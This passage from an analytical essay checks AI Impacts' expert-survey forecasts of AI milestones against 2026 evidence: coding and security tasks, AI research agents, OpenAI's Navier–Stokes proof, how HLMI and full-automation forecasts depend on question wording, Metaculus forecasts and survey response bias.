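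AI has arguably already met the milestone, because the survey's definition of "feasible" sets a low bar. A leading lab only has to be able to do the task within a year, with as much money as it needs and a system built for the purpose. As of 2026, coding agents that write, run and correct a whole web application from a description are ordinary products. It would be surprising if no leading lab could build on them to produce a payment site under those conditions.

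The website is probably already feasible by the survey's definition, since respondents were forecasting what a lab could do rather than what it had proved. Some may object that a payment site must be secure to count as working, and that security is the hardest thing to confirm from outside. They would want a published record of an unassisted run, a count of the failed attempts and a security review by people who don't work for the developer. Those are sensible demands for a demonstration, and on this stricter reading, the answer depends on whether such a record exists.

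An early arrival wouldn't show that the researchers forecast badly. The hypothetical curve with *k* = 1 that reaches 50% after five years gives a 34% chance of arrival within the first three, by October 2026, and events with a 34% chance happen often. The 2028 date is even harder to fault, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the milestone arrives by then.

### Whether AI can already find and patch the flaw

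The security task involves only one flaw in one project. The system may choose where to look, and it can fail many times. If it had an independent 1% chance of success with each project, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 projects. A leading lab can easily afford 300 attempts. This makes the task much easier than securing a particular project on request, which is what most software companies would pay for.

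The requirement that no human steps in removes some of this advantage. A system that examines 300 projects may return hundreds of suspected flaws, most of them false alarms. If engineers then pick out the real ones, they have done part of the work. To meet the requirement fully, the system has to check the suspected flaws itself, for example by showing that the program behaves incorrectly before the patch and correctly afterwards.

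The system must also patch the flaw without breaking anything that users rely on, so a patch that disables the faulty feature might not count as a success. The short description leaves unclear whether the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, must accept the patch. Requiring their acceptance would provide an independent check on quality, but it would also add human involvement, because maintainers often ask for changes first. Even if the system answered those requests by itself, a strict scorer could object that it had received more human input.

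The 100,000-user threshold is probably meant to exclude neglected hobby projects, where flaws are easy to find. It is hard to check because open-source developers seldom know how many people use their software. Anyone can copy the code, and a small component may sit unnoticed inside programs that millions of people run. The best-known projects clearly have more than 100,000 users, but experts may not have examined their code closely, so even a flaw in one of these projects may have been easy to find.

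Different kinds of evidence meet different parts of this description:

- **Planted flaws.** In a contest or benchmark, organisers can insert flaws into real software and count how many a system finds and repairs. If the system runs alone, this is good evidence of unassisted finding and patching. The flaws are artificial, though, and may be easier to spot than those that real programmers leave behind.
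- **Known flaws.** A benchmark can use old versions of popular projects whose flaws people have since fixed. The flaws are real and the projects can be large enough, but a model may have seen the published fix in its training data.
- **New flaws reported by AI developers.** These meet the conditions about a real flaw and a large project. A report of this kind meets the rest only if the system also wrote the patch and if no engineer directed the search or sorted the results.
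- **Simulated attacks.** Tests in which a model breaks into a system show that it can exploit a weakness. They don't show that it can repair one.

There is a strong case that the flaw-finding half of the milestone has already been met. AI developers have reported that their models found real flaws in widely used open-source software. Fixing a flaw is often easier than finding it, because the faulty lines are already known. A lab with both abilities would only need to combine them and let the system run, and the survey's definition allows a year for that.

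Sceptics can reply that a lab has good reasons never to run the whole process without people. A false report wastes volunteers' time, and a bad patch can put every user of the project at risk, so a responsible lab has engineers check the output before it goes to the maintainers. The public record would then contain many flaws that AI found and patched with human review, and few or none that it handled alone. The lack of unreviewed cases would be weak evidence against feasibility, because respondents had to ignore whether a lab would choose to do the task. The reviewers' role is the important detail in any such report, because the system could have managed without them if they only approved patches that were already correct, but not if they rejected most of its findings or rewrote its repairs.

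## Replicating a paper, writing one and solving an open mathematics problem

Four of the tasks AI Impacts added in 2023 are research tasks. Respondents expected AI to fine-tune a language model first, then replicate a machine learning paper, then write one, and only much later solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved such a problem with AI, while the best evidence on AI writing papers was still mostly negative.

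### The four descriptions

All four descriptions rule out further human input. Grace and colleagues worded them as follows, with the year in which the 2023 aggregate forecast reaches 50%:

- Fine-tuning (2028 or earlier): download an open-source language model and train it further, starting from a one-sentence description. The new version must do better "on some predetermined benchmark metric".
- Replication (2035): repeat a study published at a leading machine learning conference, to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge. In that event, participants test the claims of published papers and reviewers assess their reports.
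- Paper (2042): start from one sentence describing a research question, "conduct a study that would inform the answer", and write a paper that a leading conference could accept.
- Mathematics (2050): take a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and solve one of them. The description's main example is the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

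The December 2024 survey put the mathematics task slightly later, at about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes about AI and is a LEAP panelist. The delay may be due to chance. If the same share of respondents got this question as in 2023, about 140 people answered it. If their probabilities also had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the change between the two surveys would have a standard error of roughly two and a half years.

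The later date is hard to reconcile with the survey's 50% date for HLMI, which Portfolio gives as 2042, twelve years before the mathematics task. HLMI requires machines to do every task better than human workers, and human workers do occasionally solve a problem from such a list. It seems likely that respondents judged each question by how hard it sounded and did not compare the two, although a respondent could believe that machines will outdo every mathematician and still fail on problems that have defeated all of them.

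### Fine-tuning a model and replicating a study

AI has almost certainly met the fine-tuning milestone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents completed all of the engineering for two machine learning research projects without human help, which is a much larger job than downloading one model and training it further.

The description is also easy to satisfy, since any improvement counts. If a model answers 60% of a 500-question benchmark correctly, the standard error of its score is about 2.2 percentage points, so a fine-tune that changed nothing useful could still appear to improve the model about half the time. Requiring the metric to be "predetermined" prevents an agent from trying fifty benchmarks and reporting the one that went up, but the agent could still train the model on questions very like those in the test.

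Replication is harder to score. A replication benchmark typically gives an agent a published paper and compares the agent's results with the paper's. The designers have to decide whether the agent may use the original code. An agent with the code may only need to install old software and run it, while an agent without it has to reconstruct details that the paper leaves out, which is often the main difficulty for human replicators too.

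If benchmark designers split each paper into a checklist and give partial credit, the average score can be misleading, because an agent that scores 60% on every paper may not have replicated any of them. If the papers are published, a model may also have seen the results, or somebody else's replication, in training.

The survey's standard differs from both kinds of score. A report for the Reproducibility Challenge can be good even if it concludes that the original claim does not hold, as long as the work behind it is careful. The same report would fail a benchmark that only compares numbers.

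Even so, 2035 looks late. Someone replicating a paper already has the question and the method, and mostly has to build and run the experiments. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at that part of the work. They were not asked to replicate a typical conference paper to the required standard, so the result does not prove that they could, but it makes it likely that a leading lab could, within a year, build a system that does.

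### Writing a conference paper

Kirgis and colleagues argue that submitting an AI-written paper to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote it is not a good test, because peer review is too overloaded, random and uneven in quality.

Randomness in peer review helps anyone who can submit many papers. If each of 20 weak papers has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that a conference accepts at least one. A developer could then truthfully announce an accepted AI-written paper, but readers would learn little from the announcement unless it also gave the number of rejections. The randomness also makes a single rejection weak evidence that a paper is bad.

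Acceptance can also hide human work. If a researcher reads 20 AI-written papers and submits the best one, she has supplied some of the judgement the task is supposed to test. The venue matters too, because conference workshops usually accept a larger share of papers than the main conference.

Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet published, so the answers should not have been in any model's training data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the output.

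They rejected both results. The agents had written and run all the software but had not made substantial progress on either research question. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

The graders' judgment is better evidence than an acceptance letter, because they knew the questions thoroughly. But they judged only two papers, and they had a view of the right answer. An author who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The survey also asks only for a study that would "inform the answer", and leading conferences accept many papers that make modest progress. A good doctoral student given six days for the same question might also have disappointed the authors.

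The survey also counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year, which is a looser standard than the experiment's. The results from Kirgis and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that the agents of mid-2026 could do the task, but weaker reason to doubt that it was feasible by the survey's definition.

Either way, the failure is consistent with the forecast. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 19 years, the chance of arrival within three years is only about 10%.

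### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. OpenAI says the question had been open for roughly 90 years, so it counts as long-standing.

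International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began work on September 1, after hearing rumours that two researchers had resolved a related problem. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related set of fluid equations. The company then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they produced a proof after 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

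#### Whether the proof is correct

Once a proof passes a Lean check, people no longer have to follow every step of the argument. They still have to confirm that the file does not assume something it ought to prove, and that its theorem is the one the Clay Institute asked about, since a subtle mistake in a definition could mean that Lean has checked a proof of a different statement.

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the 166-page manuscript, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

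As of October 24, nobody had formally validated the result, and Todd writes that validation could take several years. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Lean proof and the mathematicians' opinion matter more than the prize for scoring the forecast, because the survey question is about whether a system can solve a problem and doesn't mention an official verdict. The result probably meets the milestone on correctness, though the formal statement could still contain a flaw.

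#### How much people helped

The extent of human input is less clear. Quanta Magazine's headline is *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but the summary below it credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI".

The company's staff chose which problem to attack, began with an easier one and then increased the number of agents a hundredfold. A lenient scorer would treat all of this as part of the initial instructions. The system described in the survey gets a list of problems and has to solve one, so it would have to choose for itself, but a list with one entry seems a small departure from the survey's conditions.

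A stricter scorer would count the rumour as a valuable hint, because knowing that experts were making progress nearby helps identify which of many famous problems is close to being solved. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The rumour turned out to be slightly wrong, as the two researchers, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had worked on a version of the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they came first on that problem.

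A complete record of what staff typed between the start of the run and the finished proof would show whether anyone steered the agents during the 88 hours. The published counts of agents, hours and messages are not enough to establish this. The origin of the proof is also disputed. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that rumours about it were circulating among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI has denied all the allegations. Private help from people working on the problem would disqualify the system, but using published mathematics would not, since human mathematicians do that too.

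#### The October manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI followed the proof with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

The manuscripts make the forecast less dependent on a single disputed proof. If even one of them solves an old, well-known problem and has a sound Lean proof, the mathematical part of the milestone is met whatever happens to the Navier–Stokes proof. But many open questions are recent or minor, so the 722 can't be treated as a count of solved problems from the survey's list. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how many problems were attempted, since solving 722 out of 1,000 would be much more impressive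 than solving 722 out of 100,000.

#### How badly the forecast did

If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and the chance of arrival within 27 years is 50%, the chance of arrival within the first three years is about 7%. If the milestone counts as met, that forecast has a Brier score of about 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. AI Impacts' actual curve averages many people's answers and could give a somewhat higher chance.

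Other forecasters were also surprised. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance by 2040, on an easier question that also counts solutions AI substantially assisted with. Forecasters who expected a long wait argued that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. That fairly describes human mathematics, but it poorly predicted what thousands of agents could do in four days.

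One wrong forecast should not discredit the whole survey, particularly when people notice it because it was wrong. The 2023 respondents expected six tasks to take more than ten years. If each task had an independent 7% chance of being achieved within three years, the chance of at least one being achieved in that time would be 35%.

### Why the last task may have come first

Mathematics has an advantage over machine learning research because a computer can check the answer. A developer can train a model on millions of problems and automatically reward it for each correct proof. When the model later works on an open problem, it can discard its mistakes without human help. Running ten thousand agents is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct answers.

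No program can reliably check whether a machine learning paper's question is good, its experiments are right and its interpretation of them is sensible. Developers have to rely on human reviewers, who are slow and disagree with each other, or on a model's own judgement, which may itself need improving.

If this explanation is right, AI should master the checkable parts of machine learning research first, and so far it has. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment handled the software, which either runs or crashes, but failed at the part that only the authors could judge. Fine-tuning, where success is a benchmark score, is the easiest of the four tasks.

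The Navier–Stokes manuscript passed the computer's check, but mathematicians who tried to learn from it found it nearly useless. Gómez-Serrano said, "The paper is not written for humans". If the survey had asked for a proof that improves human understanding, the task would not yet be done. Respondents expected AI to be able to routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals by 2045, and to solve a famous problem five years later. That order could also turn out to be wrong, since journal editors judge whether a theorem is interesting and whether people can read the proof.

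But checkable answers cannot be the whole explanation. A computer can score Angry Birds perfectly, but Rethink Priorities found that no system had beaten the best players by 2023, mostly because few people had tried. Labs have put far more effort into mathematics. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens in the Navier–Stokes run would cost $1.3 million, hundreds of times the budget of Kirgis and colleagues' agents if "thousands of dollars" means a few thousand. It is unknown how well 10,000 agents would have done on the two NeurIPS questions.

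The wording also made the mathematics task easier than it sounds. As with the security flaw, a system can fail many times, because it has to solve only one problem from a long list. The paper task specifies the research question, and the replication task specifies the study. Respondents who pictured a typical Millennium problem would have given much later dates than those who considered which problem was closest to being solved.

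These explanations can all be true. If independent mathematicians confirm hundreds of solutions from the October manuscripts across many fields, luck in choosing one problem that was ready to be solved would be a less important explanation. The effects of checkability and effort are harder to separate, since labs have probably invested in mathematics partly because they can check the answers. A lab could separate them by giving a large team of agents a machine learning question and as much computing as OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes, then letting outside experts grade the result.

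### Milestones based on what a company would give up

The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios and forecasts about AI, defines its "automated coder" milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids the problem of grading individual papers.

This definition measures AI's overall value to a company. A system could meet it and still fail at some tasks, if it did the others so quickly and cheaply that engineers could not make up for losing it. The AI also would not have to work unassisted, because the company would keep its researchers, who could tell it what to build and check its output. Conversely, an agent that completes every type of coding task once, after many failed attempts, might be less valuable than one engineer.

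No company has to make this choice, so outsiders cannot observe it. The answer also depends on how many engineers the company still has. A company that had already cut its engineers from 1,000 to 50 would find it much easier to give up the remaining 50, even if the AI had not improved since the cuts.

The group's later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", also covers the rest of the research job, including choosing experiments. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment fell short there, so the result is a reason to expect a gap between the two milestones, but only a weak reason to expect the automated coder to arrive late. AI Impacts asks about a similar job by including "AI researcher" among the occupations machines might automate, but it defines automation by how machines compare with human workers on quality and cost.

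In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group had published its original forecasting model, which relied on METR's time horizons for coding, about three months before. In August 2026, the group added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up developers' work, and its dates moved slightly earlier.

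These forecasts come from a few people who work together, so they aren't comparable to the average of a large survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and much of the same evidence, so when both move their dates by a similar amount, those shifts are hardly independent. But the forecasters publish reasoning that others can inspect, and they update their forecasts every few months.

Todd rates the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, among the most accurate recent forecasts because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. That range is the group's own estimate, however, and the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario could also be roughly right about the overall pace but far off on when a company would give up its engineers.

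## Every task, every occupation and general AI

In every round of its survey, AI Impacts has also asked when machines will outdo people at everything. It words the question in two ways and randomly assigns respondents to one or the other. In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 with one wording and 2116 with the other.

### Two definitions, one of them decades later

Grace and colleagues told one group that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told the other group that full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

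| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates from surveys up to 2023 come from the peer-reviewed paper by Grace and colleagues. The dates from the 2024 survey come from Portfolio, which gives only the 50% dates. Some accounts give the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, because AI Impacts first published that figure and later made slight changes to its code and data cleaning.

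By these definitions, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up a surgeon's job or a salesperson's. The FAOL wording is also a little looser, since it requires only that the machines "could be built". An occupation also involves deciding what to do next and taking responsibility for it, but "every task" ought to include these, since human workers do them.

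The gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL has narrowed since 2022, but mainly because both dates have moved closer to the present. The expected wait for FAOL was 3.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times as long in 2023 and 4.1 times as long in 2024, so respondents' answers to the two questions have not become more consistent.

Between 2016 and 2023, both 50% dates moved earlier, while both 10% dates moved slightly later. The 10% dates moved later partly because seven years had passed. In 2016, respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. By 2023, that date was only two years away, and respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI within four years.

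### Truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers

Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asks the same respondents when machines will be able to take over four occupations. In 2023 they expected retail salespeople to become automatable first, truck drivers around 2035, and surgeons and AI researchers last, both after 2050. They gave 2050 as the date when machines would be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

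Those two dates are also later than the HLMI date. One randomly chosen group of researchers thought machines would probably do every task better than people by 2047, while another thought machines would take longer to do the researchers' own job.

The forecast for AI researchers changed the most between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues trimmed the most extreme answers and found that, among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, the average wait for a 50% chance fell by about 22 years. It fell by about six years for surgeons and three and a half for salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. AI researcher is also the only one of the four occupations with an earlier date than in the 2016 survey.

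ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and both can write code, so it makes sense that the change was larger for AI research than for truck driving. The size of the AI research change is much less certain than its direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 35 years. Because some people answer in centuries, a few dozen respondents can move even a trimmed average a long way. Respondents in this half of the survey also skipped the AI researcher question more often than any other, though 90% answered it.

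### Testing the explanations for the gap

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they list four differences that might contribute. Other results from the survey allow a rough test of each.

**Disruption to science.** Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question may therefore have allowed for a war or a collapse that ends AI research.

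Disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the probability of HLMI reached 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, while the probability of FAOL reached 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. Suppose the FAOL group agreed with the HLMI group about everything except disruption. Disruption would then have to prevent more than 60% of the cases in which HLMI would otherwise have arrived by 2051, to lower the probability from just over 50% to 20%, but only 37.5% of the cases by 2110, to lower it from 80% to 50%. A permanent halt should prevent a growing share of cases, since there is more time for it to happen. A long but temporary setback would fit the two curves better, but the respondents would have to think such a setback more likely than not.

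Before respondents reach the FAOL question, they estimate when four occupations will become automatable. They also name a job they think will be among the last and estimate a date for it. The HLMI group isn't reminded in this way of how hard the hardest cases are.

The reminder probably has some effect. The two answers moved together between 2022 and 2023, when the trimmed average wait fell by 32 years for the self-chosen last job and by 38 years for FAOL. But respondents had already given later dates for the surgeon and the AI researcher than for HLMI before they were asked to think of a last job. The word "occupation" seems to lead respondents to give later dates even when the question is about a single one.

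Respondents may picture desk work when they read "task" and a whole person, hands included, when they read "occupation". The late date for surgeons fits this explanation, but the even later date for AI researchers doesn't. When AI Impacts asked about physical tasks directly, respondents didn't place them especially far away. They expected robots to fold laundry within ten years and to wire a new house by 2040, seven years before their date for HLMI. When respondents named the last job to be automated themselves, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56.

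Respondents may have forecast adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility, because the phrase "full automation of labor" made them think of a world in which nobody has a job. Grace and colleagues suspect this, partly from testing the questions on people. It would help explain the late forecast for surgeons, since hospitals and regulators would be slow to hand over operations. It is a weaker explanation for the forecasts about AI research, where a company can replace its own staff without asking a regulator, and truck driving, which respondents expected to become automatable early even though driverless trucks need legal approval.

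None of the four factors explains the whole gap, and the survey can't separate their effects because the FAOL questions combine them all. To separate them, AI Impacts could randomly give half the FAOL group the condition about undisrupted science and randomly let half the group skip the named occupations. If the gap remained after both changes, the wording of the definition itself would probably be the cause.

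Another result suggests that the HLMI date is closer than the FAOL date to what respondents believe about their own fields. AI Impacts asked them how far their area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Progress may be faster than the projection assumes, since 60% of respondents said it had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said it had been slower. But an area like speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, so the projection is only a rough check.

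### Why the FAOL date swings by decades

Few respondents may think FAOL has a 50% chance of happening by 2116. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 from respondents' fitted curves, and found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average reaches 50% when the low and high probabilities balance out.

An average like this is very sensitive to the size of each camp. For example, 45% of respondents might think that FAOL will never happen, while the rest expect it after a median wait of 30 years, with a constant chance each year. The average would then reach 50% after 104 years. If 5% of all respondents moved from the first camp to the second, the average would reach 50% after 78 years, which is 26 years sooner.

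The 48-year fall between 2022 and 2023 and the 18-year fall after it may partly reflect this kind of movement. The HLMI answers are less polarised, so shifts in the HLMI date are a better guide to how opinion has changed.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The other wording effect comes from whether respondents give years for fixed probabilities or probabilities for fixed years. In the HLMI question, the fixed years are 10, 20 and 40 years away. (For other milestones the last period is 50 years. AI Impacts introduced the difference by mistake in an early survey and kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

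In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents asked the fixed-probabilities question put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked the fixed-years question put it 34 years away, in 2057. The two groups were random halves of the same population and read the same definition. Even the longer estimate was shorter than the 37 years from both halves combined in 2022, so opinion did change over those fourteen months, whichever framing is better.

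To see how this looks for one person, imagine a researcher who answers the HLMI question in both forms. Each time, her answers match the median replies that Adamczewski tabulated:

| Years after the survey | Fixed-probabilities answers | Fixed-years answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | |

She contradicts herself at 20 years, giving a probability of 50% in one form and 30% in the other. Her 50% date is 2043 in the first form and 2063 in the second. Joining each set of answers with a straight line and weighting the two lines equally gives a combined probability of 40% at 20 years and 50% after about 29 years, in 2052. She never gave that date and might reject it.

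It is uncertain why people answer the two forms differently, but the wording of each could influence them. Someone asked when the chance will reach 90% may assume that it will, and then pick a year that sounds reasonable. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can easily write "10%" for a date 40 years away, but in the other form she would have to write "never" or a very large number. The list of 10, 20 and 40 years may also suggest to respondents that the relevant period is decades long.

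The effect is just as clear for an ordinary job. Among respondents given the fixed-years form, the median chance that a machine could replace a retail salesperson by 2043 was 50%, while about 85% of those given the fixed-probabilities form said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

### Reanalysing the 2023 answers

Adamczewski tested how much the published dates depend on the analysts' choices. He changed the curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's answers, then the way it combines the curves.

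Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the individual fits were extremely poor. The original software chose the gamma curve with the smallest squared error in probability. When no curve came close to all three points, this method tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1, though the error looks small on a chart.

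He tried a different measure of error that penalises such mistakes heavily, and a family of flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither made much difference to the aggregate forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. The choice of curve matters more for dates soon after the survey, such as the forecast date for the payment website.

The method of combining curves matters much more. Adamczewski took the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the mean. If five people give a year probabilities of 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. In the survey data, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, because the confident minority pulls the mean up in the early years and the doubters hold it down in the late ones. The median therefore makes the group look more certain about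 the date than the mean.

He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two versions of one question. Together with the median and the flexible curves, this gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

One argument for merging the HLMI and FAOL results is that readers otherwise choose whichever number they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that report at least one of the two results. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He also points out that AI Impacts already merges the answers to its two question framings, although those disagree as well.

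The case against merging is that 2073 hides how much the answers depend on the wording, which is the most informative thing about them. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is. He is much surer that a chart should show the spread of opinion, which any single year quoted from this survey, his or the original, leaves out. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranges from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

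### Metaculus and its bundles of tests

Metaculus users forecast when "the first general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Metaculus has to be able to check whether this has happened, so it replaces "every task" with four tests. A single system must pass a long adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must also do well on exam questions from many subjects and on programming problems.

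A companion question about "weakly general AI" uses an easier set of tasks: a less demanding Turing test, a language puzzle test, school-leaving mathematics and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

These bundles of tests are much narrower than HLMI. A system could pass every test and still be worse than people at most jobs, or cost more. But the bundles are stricter in one respect, because somebody has to run the tests and announce the result. If a lab could build such a system but chose not to, the system would be feasible in the survey's sense, but the Metaculus question would not resolve.

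Grace and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus's general AI question was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for general AI, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for weakly general AI. So the date for general AI moved at least ten months later during a year and a half in which AI improved quickly.

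This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a bundle resolves only when a system passes its hardest test. For example, forecasters might give AI a 50% chance of passing the language tests by 2031 and a 50% chance of assembling the car by then. If they treat the two as independent, the chance of both is 25%. If language models then improve so much that the first chance rises to 95%, but slow progress in robotics lowers the second to 25%, the chance of both drops to about 24%, despite dramatic progress on most of the bundle.

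A forecast date also moves a year later every year if the expected wait stays constant. Forecasters' expected wait barely changed, from six or seven years in January 2025, when the forecast date was 2031, to a little over six in July 2026, when it was October 2032. Forecasters have to allow for practical obstacles that could add to the delay, since labs may have no reason to set up a long Turing test or to teach a robot to build model cars. The users who forecast in 2026 may also differ from those who forecast in 2025.

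Under a looser definition, some researchers think general AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined general AI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22% of the researchers said general AI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll was small and took place almost two years after the latest AI Impacts survey, so the definition isn't the only difference between them. Still, "a wide range" is far easier to satisfy than "every", and the poll set no condition on cost. LEAP uses a stricter definition that covers nearly all non-physical jobs, and its median expert in 2026 gave 2050, assuming that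 such AI arrives before 2100.

### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

The share of invited researchers who reply fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when 2,052 people answered 19,874 invitations. These rates are low but not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 online surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

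A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To look for signs of this, the team compared public information about 369 randomly chosen respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 survey. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and industry researchers were 61% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

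Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant connection with the date people gave for HLMI, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so too few replies from Asia would make the aggregate date too late. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave their region had studied in Asia, and raising that share to make up for the lower response rate would make the aggregate date only about half a year earlier.

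The shortage of industry researchers is harder to assess. The category includes people at banks and phone makers as well as researchers at the few companies that train the most capable models, whose views would be the most interesting. Adding more researchers from those few companies might still change the average less than one would expect. If their share of the sample rose from 2% to 10%, and they gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 while everyone else gave it 50%, the average for 2047 would rise by about 2.4 percentage points, which would move the 50% date one or two years earlier. Their absence matters more to a reader who thinks they know something the other researchers don't, because an average that counts everyone equally would obscure their opinion even if more of them took part.

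The team also tried to keep people with strong views from dominating the replies. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, although it linked to earlier surveys where recipients could find out more. People who started the survey answered an average of 96% of the questions they saw. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, which is good evidence that the survey didn't mainly attract enthusiasts and worriers. It also means most of the forecasts come from people who hadn't thought very deeply about the question before, which may be one reason why small changes in wording affect their answers so much.

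Inviting authors from more venues doesn't explain the earlier dates in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two, but the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed by only about three months between authors from the two original conferences and the rest. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the difference was about six years, whereas the 50% date had moved 48 years earlier since the previous survey.

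## Doing a remote worker's job

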